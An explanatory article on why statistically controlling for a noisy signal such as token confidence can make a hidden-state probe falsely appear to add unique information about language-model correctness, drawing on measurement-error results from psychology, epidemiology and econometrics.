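# Why statistically controlling for one model signal to isolate another can mislead evaluators

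## What does it mean to control for one model signal while studying another?

Researchers can often predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly without checking the answer. One easily computed predictor is token confidence, the probability (usually on a log scale) that the model assigned to the tokens it produced. Another comes from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing each token. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to turn those vectors into a score for some property, such as the chance that the answer is right. The two predictors overlap because questions that are hard for the model tend to get low values on both. To find out whether the probe adds information beyond token confidence, evaluators usually control for token confidence statistically and check whether the probe score still predicts success.

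Suppose a model attempts each of many questions several times, and let $Y$ be the share of its attempts at a question that are correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimated models' success rates this way, sampling 50 answers per question from smaller models and 5 from a larger one. Let $X$ be the focal signal, whose own contribution is being studied, and $Z$ the control signal. Here $X$ is the probe score for the question and $Z$ is the token confidence. A "signal" is any number computed from a model's behaviour or internals, including benchmark scores and confidence that the model states in words.

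### Signals, constructs and error

Evaluators usually use token confidence to stand for something else, such as how hard the question is for the model. Psychologists call such an underlying property a construct. Specifying the construct helps, because even "difficulty" can refer to more than one. On competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict how hard human students had found each problem and, separately, how often the model solved it. The probes' predictions had rank correlations with the true values of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

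The standard way to write down the gap between a signal and what lies behind it comes from classical test theory, a framework from educational and psychological testing. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that nearly all current AI evaluations rest on it without announcing the fact. In words, an observed value is a true score plus an error. In symbols,

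$$X = T_X + E_X, \qquad Z = T_Z + E_Z.$$

The true score $T$ is the value the signal would average out to over many repetitions of the measurement. The error $E$ has mean zero and no correlation with $T$, so the variances add up: $\mathrm{var}(X) = \mathrm{var}(T_X) + \mathrm{var}(E_X)$. Reliability is the true-score part of that sum,

$$\text{reliability of } X = \frac{\mathrm{var}(T_X)}{\mathrm{var}(X)},$$

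or the share of the signal's variance across questions that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement under equivalent conditions. If token confidence has a variance of 10 across questions and 7 of that would come back on a fresh run, its reliability is 0.7.

A signal's true score can differ from the construct the signal is meant to measure. Validity is how far a signal measures that construct, and high reliability does not guarantee it. For example, prompt length has a reliability of 1, because counting a prompt's tokens twice gives the same number, but it is a poor measure of how hard the prompt is. Jo and Wilson add a complication that matters particularly for AI. The classical model assumes random error, but the wording of a question, the sampling temperature and the surrounding context can all shift an AI model's results systematically. If the evaluator repeats the measurement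 with the same wording, the shift recurs and is counted as true score.

### Regression, partial correlation and residualizing

Multiple regression is the most common way to control for $Z$. The evaluator fits

$$Y = a + b_X X + b_Z Z + \text{residual}$$

by ordinary least squares, which picks the values of $a$, $b_X$ and $b_Z$ that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. The coefficient $b_X$ is then the difference in predicted success between two questions that have the same $Z$ and differ by one unit in $X$.

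Another method is residualizing, in which the evaluator regresses $X$ on $Z$ alone and subtracts the prediction from $X$, leaving the part of $X$ that has no linear relation to $Z$. Partial correlation residualizes both $X$ and $Y$ on $Z$, then correlates the residuals.

An example with five made-up questions shows that these procedures are more similar than they look. The signals are on an arbitrary scale, and $Y$ is in percent.

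| Question | $X$ (probe) | $Z$ (confidence) | $Y$ (% correct) | $X$ residual | $Y$ residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 | +1 | +10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 25 | −1 | −15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 65 | −1 | +5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 70 | +1 | 0 |

When the probe is the only predictor, each extra point of $X$ is associated with a success rate 8.6 percentage points higher. Regressing on both signals gives $Y = 20 + 5X + 5Z$, so the probe's coefficient falls to 5.

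We can get the same answer using residuals. The best line for $X$ given $Z$ is $X = Z$, and the best line for $Y$ given $Z$ is $Y = 20 + 10Z$. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values gives the last two columns. To regress the $Y$ residuals on the $X$ residuals, we multiply the two columns row by row and add the products, which gives $10 + 15 + 0 - 5 + 0 = 20$. We then divide by the sum of the squared $X$ residuals, which is 4, to get 5.

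This result follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, by which the coefficient of $X$ in the full regression always equals the coefficient from regressing residuals on residuals. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, traces the theorem to the statistician Udny Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra and requires no assumption about how the data arose. The conventional standard errors of the two versions differ only by a correction for degrees of freedom, which is large with five questions and negligible with five thousand.

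The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that residualizing $X$ is crucial but residualizing $Y$ is not. In the table, regressing the raw success rates on the $X$ residuals still gives the controlled coefficient of 5, while regressing the $Y$ residuals on the raw probe scores gives 1.4. An evaluator who subtracts the part of the outcome that token confidence predicts, and then correlates the remainder with the raw probe score, is therefore running a different analysis from controlling for token confidence.

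The theorem also shows that "controlling for token confidence" means removing from $X$ whatever can be linearly predicted from the recorded values of $Z$. The calculation doesn't use $T_Z$ or the construct behind it.

### Added R² and added AUROC

A coefficient depends on the signal's units, so evaluators usually report how much the signal improves the prediction. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $Y$ that a regression explains, and added $R^2$ is the $R^2$ with both signals minus the $R^2$ with $Z$ alone. In the example, it is $0.81 - 0.74 = 0.07$. Many papers call this quantity the unique contribution of $X$. The partial correlation in the same data is 0.53, which looks much more impressive, but its square, 0.29, is a share of only the variance that token confidence left unexplained. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, logistic regression has counterparts of $R^2$; *Reported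 Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses McFadden's version to compare how three confidence signals predict a model's correctness and its decisions to abstain.

The more common measure for right-or-wrong outcomes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Added AUROC is again a difference between two fitted models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) wanted to predict which questions a model would start getting wrong after an update. They fitted one logistic regression on confidence and another on confidence plus a candidate signal, and defined added AUROC as the difference between the two regressions' AUROCs on held-out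 data. They argue that a high AUROC for the candidate alone is not enough, because a signal can score well merely by duplicating information already in the confidence score.

A signal can also predict correctness less well than another and still add information to it. For one code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.677 for a correctness probe and 0.703 for the log-probability of the completion. These figures show which signal predicts better, but not whether combining them would beat 0.703. In a shape-categorization task in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.908, the model's answer-logit confidence alone reached 0.815, and the two together reached 0.922. With 14,520 trials, that gain of 0.014 over stimulus strength alone had a p-value of about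 $10^{-60}$. The p-value is evidence that the gain is not due to sampling chance, but it is almost no help in judging whether the gain is large enough to matter.

### Three claims from one coefficient

Suppose the probe passes, meaning its coefficient is clearly positive and AUROC rises on held-out questions. Evaluators use that one result to support three different claims.

- **The predictive claim:** the probe score improves prediction for someone who already has this particular $Z$.
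- **The construct claim:** the probe measures a different property from the one token confidence measures.
- **The causal claim:** that property has an influence of its own on whether the model succeeds.

Only the predictive claim follows more or less directly. Psychologists call it incremental validity, which Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, define as whether a measure adds to the prediction of an outcome beyond what other sources of data can predict. They credit the concept to Lee Sechrest, who proposed in 1963 that a test intended for practical use should improve on information that is cheap and routine to collect, such as a short case history or a brief interview. In one of their examples, from hiring, tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance, and adding a work sample raises the combined correlation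 to 0.63, which increases $R^2$ from 0.26 to 0.40.

How much a signal appears to add can depend heavily on which $Z$ is controlled for. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether hidden states add anything to surface features of an answer, including its length and token confidence. On 599 logic questions, the hidden states added 0.095 to the AUROC. When Kirin added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline, leaving the probe's inputs and the outcome unchanged, the gain shrank to 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On an older set of 680 questions, the same change only reduced the gain from 0.111 to 0.106.

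The predictive claim can be true even when the construct claim is false. Suppose a room has two imprecise thermometers. The average of their readings will usually be closer to the real temperature than either reading alone, so the second thermometer adds information even though both measure the same thing. Similarly, a probe score and token confidence might both be noisy measures of how hard a question is for the model. The probe would then keep a positive coefficient after controlling for token confidence, even though it measures only difficulty. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe how readily researchers infer the construct claim from the predictive one. Researchers find that two measures each predict an outcome while controlling for the other, and conclude that the measures tap two distinct constructs.

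Sechrest had already noted that a measure can have incremental validity simply because it is more reliable than the other measures. Hunsley and Meyer conclude that such a gain may be useful for accurate prediction but irrelevant to finding out whether the measure contributes "truly unique variance".

The predictive claim is therefore enough for someone building a monitor, a system that flags doubtful answers for review or passes them to another model. If the probe catches more wrong answers for the same number of reviews, on questions like those the monitor will face in use, it improves the monitor whatever the source of the gain. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probe scores to route questions among several models and matched the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower inference cost, without needing to settle what the probe measures. The source of the gain matters to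 the builder mainly because of cost, since averaging token confidence over a few runs might achieve the same thing without access to hidden states.

Interpretability researchers usually want more than this, and they tend to word their conclusions accordingly. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, residualized every dimension of a model's hidden state on prompt length and retrained a probe to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. This is good evidence that the probe does more than pick up a linear effect of length. But it does not establish that the procedure measures "how much of a raw signal is genuinely its own", as Di Cicco also says. The 444 tasks ranged from easy to hard, and what remains after subtracting length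 could still be the topic of the task or some other feature of the prompt that correlates with difficulty.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, are more careful about a similar step. They found that an entity's overall frequency often predicts a model's accuracy even after accounting for the frequency of the particular name in the question, and they say this "suggests" that the model's access to a fact is linked across names. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on how well a count of one name captures the model's exposure to that name.

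The causal claim needs still more evidence, because even a probe that measures a separate construct might be picking up a by-product of the computation. Regression is little help. Regressing $y$ on $x$ gives the same t-statistic as regressing $x$ on $y$, a result set as a homework problem in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), so the fit contains no information about the direction of the relationship. Partial correlation has the same symmetry. If we swap the probe score and the success rate in the five-question table, it is still 0.53. Kirin does not make the causal claim, noting that the probes read the model from outside and that nothing in the results shows the model itself using the information.

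Many researchers still read coefficients this way. In *Problems with “incremental validity”*, a blog post on Westfall and Yarkoni's paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks they do so because it meets "a need, or a perceived need", to disentangle their causal stories.

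## How does a noisy control create a unique contribution that does not exist?

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with a simulation in which hot summer days increase both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, but the sales have no effect on the deaths. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Westfall and Yarkoni then replace the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt, on a seven-point scale with a reliability of 0.40. The partial correlation is now 0.33, and an analyst who had only the ratings would conclude that ice-cream sales help predict deaths even after accounting for heat. The same false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 reruns, so it wasn't due to an unlucky sample.

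Controlling for the ratings does not fully control for temperature, because days with the same rating still differ in temperature. Among days that people rated 5, the hotter ones tend to have both more ice-cream sales and more deaths, so the two remain correlated. Similarly, two questions with identical token confidence may differ in how hard they are for a language model, and a probe that picks up difficulty at all will tend to score the easier one higher. Vanhove (2015) notes in *Controlling for confounding variables in correlational research* that controlling for a measure of a confound usually corrects too little for the confound itself.

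Westfall and Yarkoni describe a reliability of 0.40 as fairly typical for a single questionnaire item. Adding up six such items would give a scale with the conventionally acceptable reliability of 0.8. The algebra below shows that the false result also occurs at much higher reliabilities.

### Two signals, one construct

Suppose the probe score $X$ and the token confidence $Z$ both measure a single construct $T$, namely how easy a question is for the model. To keep the formulas short, we rescale all the variables to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

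$$X = \sqrt{a}\,T + E_X, \qquad Z = \sqrt{c}\,T + E_Z,$$

where $a$ is the reliability of the probe score and $c$ the reliability of token confidence. The success rate $Y$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $T$. We assume that the errors are independent of each other, of $T$ and of $Y$, so that easiness is the only thing connecting the three variables. By construction, then, the probe measures nothing that token confidence does not also measure.

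The correlations follow by multiplication. $X$ and $Y$ correlate at $\rho\sqrt{a}$, $Z$ and $Y$ at $\rho\sqrt{c}$, and $X$ and $Z$ at $\sqrt{ac}$. The last of these is also the slope for predicting $X$ from $Z$, so residualizing the probe score on token confidence means subtracting $\sqrt{ac}\,Z$ from $X$:

$$X - \sqrt{ac}\,Z = \sqrt{a}\,(1-c)\,T + E_X - \sqrt{ac}\,E_Z.$$

The first term on the right causes the problem. The probe score originally contained $\sqrt{a}\,T$, and the subtraction leaves a fraction $1-c$ of it. If token confidence has a reliability of 0.6, the "residual" probe score retains 40% of its original easiness component.

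Subtracting $\sqrt{a/c}\,Z$ from $X$ would remove $T$ completely. Least squares subtracts less because it minimizes the variance of what is left over, and subtracting more of $Z$ brings in more of the noise $E_Z$. Subtracting the best prediction of $X$ based on a noisy $Z$ therefore leaves some of $T$ behind.

To get the partial correlation, we take the covariance of this residual with $Y$, which is $\rho\sqrt{a}(1-c)$, and divide by the standard deviations of the two residuals:

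$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{a}\,(1-c)}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2c)(1-ac)}}.$$

As long as the probe measures easiness to some degree and easiness matters for success, this is zero only if $c = 1$. The formula doesn't contain the number of questions, so collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading value.

If the probe has a reliability of $a = 0.8$ and easiness correlates with success at $\rho = 0.7$, the simple correlation between probe score and success is 0.63. This table shows how controlling for token confidence changes that correlation.

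| Reliability of $Z$ ($c$) | Correlation of $Z$ and $Y$ | Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Partial correlation of $X$ and $Y$ | Added $R^2$ from $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

The two signals measure the same thing, so any difference in their results comes entirely from their reliabilities. Yet with $c = 0.6$, the evaluator would find a partial correlation of 0.41 for the probe and an added $R^2$ of 0.12, on top of the 0.29 that token confidence explains alone. Many papers would report this as a substantial unique contribution. The standardized regression coefficients look even more persuasive, at 0.48 for the probe and 0.21 for token confidence, because they make the probe seem more than twice as important.

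As with the second thermometer, the improvement in prediction is real, but there is no second property behind it.

### What counts as noise

The formula is a special case of one that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1965. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) reprints a version of Kahneman's formula in which $\sqrt{a}$ and $\rho$ are the correlations of $X$ and $Y$ with the true value of the controlled variable. So $X$ only has to correlate with $T$, and doesn't need to be a measure of it in any ordinary sense. Ice-cream sales, for example, correlate with temperature, though nobody would use them to measure temperature.

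A noisy control distorts the result regardless of how it is causally related to the predictor. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) derives the squared partial correlation step by step for nutrition research. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether energy intake predicts blood pressure after controlling for sodium intake. Sodium intake might influence energy intake, energy intake might influence sodium intake, or the two might be correlated only because salty food is often high in calories. All three possibilities can produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test, so an imperfect measure of sodium distorts the answer equally in each.

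A low $c$ can also reflect more than random noise. In the derivation, $c$ is the squared correlation between $Z$ and the construct, which can be low even when $Z$ is perfectly repeatable. If a model always picks its most probable next token, its token confidence on a given prompt will be practically identical on every run. But token confidence also depends on things like how many equally good wordings an answer has. Suppose such influences account for 40% of its variance and are unrelated to the probe score or to success. They would recur on every run, so a repeat measurement would put the reliability at 1, yet the evaluator would get exactly the results in the $c = 0.6$ row. A linear control may also leave part of the confounding in place if the true relationship is not a straight line, as Vanhove notes.

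Self-reported energy intake in nutrition research is an extreme case. According to Zoh and colleagues, a pooled analysis of five large studies found that these reports explained less than 10% of the variance in true intake. Some researchers defend the reports because they are reproducible, but Zoh and colleagues compare this to using a mismarked measuring tape. A control this noisy belongs in the top row of the table, where adjusting for it moves the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.60. A paper could truthfully say that the association "remained strong after controlling for" the confounder, even though the adjustment had done almost nothing.

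Kahneman's formula requires correlations with true values, which nobody observes. Sorjonen and colleagues therefore derive the standardized coefficient that $X$ should get if it has no independent association with $Y$, using only observed correlations and the reliability of the control:

$$\text{expected coefficient} = \frac{r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-r_{XZ}^2)}.$$

For the example with $c = 0.6$ it gives 0.48, the coefficient found above. They apply it to a published study of elderly patients with heart failure, which had concluded that frailty and depression are each independently associated with quality of life. After adjustment for frailty, depression had a coefficient of −0.33 on the physical side of quality of life. Even if depression had no independent association, we should expect a coefficient of −0.33 with a frailty measure of reliability 0.7, and −0.09 with one of reliability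 0.9. The published coefficient is therefore decent evidence of an independent association if the reliability was 0.9 and no evidence if it was 0.7, but a regression table doesn't contain the reliability.

### Two constructs that overlap

An evaluator may object that the probe plainly measures something other than difficulty. This can be true without making the coefficient trustworthy. Suppose the probe reads, without any error, how familiar the topic of a question is to the model. Call this $T_1$, so that $X = T_1$. Token confidence is still a noisy measure of easiness, $T_2$, and this time it is convenient to leave it in the units of $T_2$, so that $Z = T_2 + E_Z$. Success depends on both constructs:

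$$Y = \beta_1 T_1 + \beta_2 T_2 + \text{residual}.$$

The evaluator wants to know $\beta_1$, the influence of familiarity among questions that are equally easy.

Questions on familiar topics also tend to be easier. Let $\pi$ be the slope for predicting easiness from familiarity, and write $T_2 = \pi T_1 + V$, where $V$ is the part of easiness that has no linear relation to familiarity. Someone who knows only the probe score would guess that a question's easiness is $\pi X$. Token confidence then adds the information $Z - \pi X$, which equals $V + E_Z$, a mixture of genuine differences in easiness and noise. The best linear guess takes this information at a discount:

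$$\text{best guess of } T_2 = \pi X + \lambda\,(Z - \pi X), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(E_Z)}.$$

Putting this guess in place of $T_2$ in the equation for $Y$ and collecting terms gives the coefficients that the regression approaches as the number of questions grows:

$$b_X \to \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\pi\,(1-\lambda), \qquad b_Z \to \beta_2\,\lambda.$$

Even if familiarity has no influence of its own, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the probe's coefficient is $\beta_2\pi(1-\lambda)$. Without the control, it would be $\beta_2\pi$, so $\lambda$ is the share of the confounding that the control removes.

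We can think of $\lambda$ as the reliability of token confidence among questions with the same probe score. If $\delta$ is the correlation between the two constructs,

$$\lambda = \frac{c\,(1-\delta^2)}{1-c\,\delta^2}.$$

$\lambda$ can be far below $c$. For example, if the control has a respectable reliability of $c = 0.8$ and easiness has a variance of 1, the noise in token confidence has a variance of 0.25, because $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If the constructs correlate at $\delta = 0.9$, the probe score accounts for 81% of the variance in easiness, leaving 0.19. The noise is unrelated to the probe score, so all 0.25 of its variance remains. Therefore $\lambda = 0.19/(0.19 + 0.25)$, or about 0.43, and the control makes less than half the intended adjustment.

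If familiarity also has a variance of 1, $\pi$ is 0.9 and the probe's coefficient is $0.51\beta_2$, though its true influence is zero. Token confidence's coefficient is $0.43\beta_2$, or $0.48\beta_2$ if we standardize it to allow for its larger spread. The probe therefore looks slightly more important than token confidence, which measures the actual cause. Token confidence would need a reliability of about 0.98 to remove nine tenths of the confounding. If the constructs correlated at 0.5 instead, a reliability of 0.8 would give a $\lambda$ of 0.75. Controls are therefore least effective when the focal signal and the confounder overlap heavily, which is usually why the evaluator wanted a control.

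In *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, Brunner and Austin (2009) derive a more general limit that allows for error in both predictors. It reduces to the expression above when $X$ is exact and $\beta_1 = 0$. They also show that the limit holds whether or not the variables are normally distributed.

Comparisons between groups are a common case of an exact $X$, because researchers usually know for certain which group a unit belongs to. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a model does worse on law questions than on mathematics questions after controlling for token confidence. *Using Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA) With Fallible Covariates* (Culpepper and Aguinis, 2011) gives a formula for the $R^2$ that group membership falsely adds in such comparisons. This false $R^2$ is proportional to $(1-c)^2$, and it is zero if the groups have the same average on the control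 variable. Random assignment protects an experiment from the problem because it equalizes those averages apart from chance.

### Why error in a single predictor looks harmless

With one predictor, measurement error makes results conservative, as many researchers learned in their first statistics course. If $Y = \beta T + \text{residual}$ and we regress $Y$ on a noisy $X = T + E_X$, the slope tends to $a\beta$, where $a$ is the reliability of $X$. A reliability of 0.8 turns a true slope of 10 into 8, and a true slope of zero stays zero. Brunner and Austin suspect that familiarity with this case gives analysts "a false sense of security".

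With two predictors, the control's own coefficient still shrinks, from $\beta_2$ to $\lambda\beta_2$, but the part it loses, multiplied by $\pi$, is added to the other predictor's coefficient. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls this "weight shifting".

A puzzle in corporate finance led Abel to the subject. According to a widely used theory, a company's investment should depend on the ratio of its market value to the replacement cost of its capital, and its cash flow should add nothing once that ratio is known. Yet many studies have found that cash flow has a significant positive coefficient in regressions that include the ratio. Abel suggests that the ratio is a noisy measure of the quantity it stands for, and that cash flow correlates with that quantity. If so, the regressions are not evidence against the theory.

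Abel shows that an irrelevant variable can get a nonzero coefficient even if it is uncorrelated with every relevant variable, provided it correlates with another irrelevant variable that is itself correlated with the mismeasured relevant variable. Suppose prompt length affects the probe score but is unrelated to easiness or success. In a regression on token confidence, probe score and prompt length, length would still get a nonzero coefficient, because subtracting the length component from the probe score makes it a better proxy for easiness. An evaluator could easily mistake this coefficient for an effect of length on success.

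The effect of noise also depends on where the noisy variable is in the regression. Random error in the outcome adds scatter but doesn't change the expected slope. Economists often check for confounding by adding a suspected confounder to the regression as a control. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, 2019) therefore recommends making the suspected confounder the outcome instead and testing whether $X$ predicts it. This test is generally more powerful, particularly when the measure of the confounder is noisy. Our evaluator would regress token confidence on the probe score. A clear relationship between them would show that there is confounding for a noisy control to miss, though it wouldn't prove that the probe's contribution is false.

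### A result that researchers keep rediscovering

Brunner and Austin trace warnings about this problem back to the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who observed in 1936 that error in a controlled variable can bias partial correlations, and to the 1938 edition of Ronald Fisher's handbook for research workers. In *Large-Sample Covariance Analysis When the Control Variable Is Fallible*, Lord (1958) found that the usual analysis for comparing groups does not adjust adequately for initial differences when the control variable contains error, and he proposed a significance test that allows for this error. Lord's journal article followed in 1960 and Kahneman's formula in 1965. In 1968, William Cochran described the consequences for multiple regression, including the bias that error in one predictor causes in the coefficient of another.

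The problem soon became politically important. In 1969, evaluators of Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor children, reported that children in its summer-only version did worse on an educational test than children who had not taken part, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. This suggested that the programme was harmful. Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher objected in 1970 that the measure of socioeconomic status contained error, so adjusting for it couldn't fully correct for differences between the groups. Brunner and Austin report that later analyses, which allowed for the error, ruled out harm, and researchers then disagreed only about whether the programme had a benefit.

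O'Connor (1973), in *Why Matching, Analysis of Covariance, and Multiple Regression Analysis Generally Fail*, argued that the fundamental problem is the tendency of members of naturally occurring groups to regress toward their own group's average, rather than measurement error. For evaluators, this implies that making a control more repeatable may not be enough, which fits the earlier point that a perfectly repeatable token confidence can still be an incomplete measure of difficulty.

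Epidemiologists developed the same idea and call it residual confounding, the confounding that remains after adjusting for an imperfect measure of the confounder. In *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980), Sander Greenland showed that putting people in the wrong category of a confounder partly removes the ability to control for it. In *Declaring independence* (1990), George Davey Smith and Andrew Phillips cited a review that had counted 246 risk factors for coronary heart disease, many of them supposedly "independent" of the others, and remarked that the disease is unlikely to have 246 separate causes. In *Confounding in epidemiological studies* (1992), they asked why supposedly independent effects "may not be all they seem".

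*Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* (1996) examined how large this bias can be in realistic data. If error made up 40% of the observed variance in a continuous confounder, a variable with no effect could appear to change the risk of disease by as much as 30%. This happened only where confounding was strong, but the same measurement error also makes strong confounding harder to detect. In the example with $c = 0.6$, easiness correlates with success at 0.70 and with the probe score at 0.89, but the evaluator sees only token confidence, which correlates with them at 0.54 and 0.69.

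## When does the false contribution grow, shrink or change sign?

Collecting more questions makes the estimate of a false contribution more precise but does not correct it, so an evaluator becomes more likely to find a statistically significant contribution that does not exist.

### More data makes the false result more certain

Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this happens. Their false-positive rate is the chance that the focal signal gets a significant coefficient when the confounder fully accounts for its relation to the outcome. A sound test at the usual threshold has a rate of 5%. They gave both signals the same reliability and used a single value for the correlation between the two constructs and the correlation between the confounder and the outcome. The last column of this table is an addition to their results and gives the rate that the same model implies if that correlation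 stays at 0.5 in every row.

| Sample size | Correlation | Rate, reliability 0.4 | Rate, reliability 0.8 | Rate, reliability 0.8, correlation fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% | 100% |

Westfall and Yarkoni lowered the correlation as the sample grew because small laboratory experiments tend to study large effects and population studies small ones. That choice hides much of the influence of sample size. With the correlation fixed, a measure reliable enough for most psychologists gives a false positive almost every time once the sample is large enough.

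Brunner and Austin proved that the rate tends to 100% as the sample grows, except in special cases such as uncorrelated predictors. They also simulated 75 million data sets, 10,000 for each of 7,500 combinations of conditions. In one set of conditions, both signals had a reliability of 0.9, the constructs correlated at 0.75 and the confounder explained half the variance in the outcome. The false-positive rate was 10% with 50 observations, 31% with 250, 53% with 500 and 83% with 1,000. (The published table prints the wrong correlations above its columns; 0.75 is the value given in the description of the design.)

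The problem also occurs outside ordinary least squares. Brunner and Austin simulated a binary outcome and used logistic regression, as evaluators do for right-or-wrong answers. With a control whose reliability was only 0.5, they got 957 false positives in 1,000 data sets of 250 observations. In another simulation, the control had no random noise, but replacing its values with their ranks was alone enough to produce 544 false positives in 1,000. Shear and Zumbo (2013), in *False Positives in Multiple Regression*, also found false positive rates approaching 100%. They attributed the problem to a mismatch between the data researchers have, the assumptions of the model and the inferences researchers hope to make.

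Evaluations of AI models are highly vulnerable to this error because they can easily include thousands of questions, enough to make even a small false contribution statistically significant. Suppose token confidence has a reliability of 0.9 in the earlier example, where it and the probe measure the same construct. The probe's false added $R^2$ is only about 0.01, but with 10,000 questions its expected t-statistic is about 16, far too large to attribute to chance. To keep the false-positive rate at about one in six, token confidence would need a reliability of roughly 0.98 with 500 questions and 0.995 with 10,000. A minimum effect size is a better safeguard than a p-value because it does not become easier to pass as the data grow, but it only screens out small errors. Ignoring any added $R^2$ below 0.05 would exclude the false contribution here but not the 0.12 that arose with a reliability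 of 0.6.

Reporting estimates instead of significance tests doesn't solve the problem either. Westfall and Yarkoni considered a case with a true partial correlation of 0.01, strong confounding, reliabilities of 0.4 and 100 observations. The average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value. They add that Bayesian models have the same problem unless they account for measurement error.

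A recent simulation shows that the error persists in deep neural networks. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate what an image itself contributes to a prediction, apart from a background variable (such as a patient's age in medical imaging) that affects both the image and the outcome. Their method adds the background variable as a control in the network's final layer. They generated artificial images for which they knew the right answer, then replaced the control with a weighted mix of its true value and random noise. They varied the noise weight from 0 to 1 and the sample size from 400 to 25,600, and repeated each setting 50 times.

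The bias in the image's estimated contribution shrank as the sample grew when the control was noise-free, but levelled off when the control was noisy, at a higher level the more noise there was. When the control was pure noise, the bias matched that of a network with no control. The variance of the estimates hardly changed with the noise, so an evaluator who repeated the analysis on fresh samples would see consistent results and no sign of the bias. Pfeuffer and colleagues conclude that more data does not compensate for a noisy control.

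### When the units are a dozen models

Some evaluations compare models rather than questions. An evaluator with only twelve models might test whether scores on one benchmark predict performance in real use after controlling for scores on another. With the numbers from the single-construct example, including reliabilities of 0.8 for the focal score and 0.6 for the control, the false partial correlation is still about 0.41. But with twelve models, the partial correlation in a sample must exceed 0.60 to be significant, which would happen in roughly 23% of samples.

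A false-positive rate of 23% is much lower than the near-certainty of a false positive with thousands of questions, but it is still more than four times the nominal 5%. With only twelve models, a result must exceed 0.60 to be significant, so the false contributions that evaluators report as significant will be even larger than the average false contribution. If they observed 0.41, the 95% interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.81, so they would learn very little. Models from the same developer may also resemble each other, in which case twelve models provide less information than twelve independent observations.

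Schuberth, Rosseel and colleagues (2025) studied small samples in *The effect of measurement error on hypothesis testing*. They also found that methods that ignore measurement error have substantially inflated false-positive rates when the constructs behind the predictors are correlated.

### Which signal is noisy matters more than how much noise there is

Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate is highest at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, and falls towards 5% as reliability approaches 0 or 1. This seems to imply that a very unreliable control is safer than a moderately reliable one. Zoh and colleagues worried that nutrition researchers might conclude this and stop measuring some confounders.

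They showed that the peak arises only because the calculation assumes both signals have the same reliability. Lowering the control's reliability lets more confounding through, but lowering the focal signal's reliability makes any association harder to detect. In the single-construct example with equal reliabilities, the false partial correlation is 0.21 when both reliabilities are 0.1, rises to 0.33 at 0.5 and falls back to 0.20 at 0.9. If the signals' errors are independent, improving only the control, $Z$, always lowers the false partial correlation.

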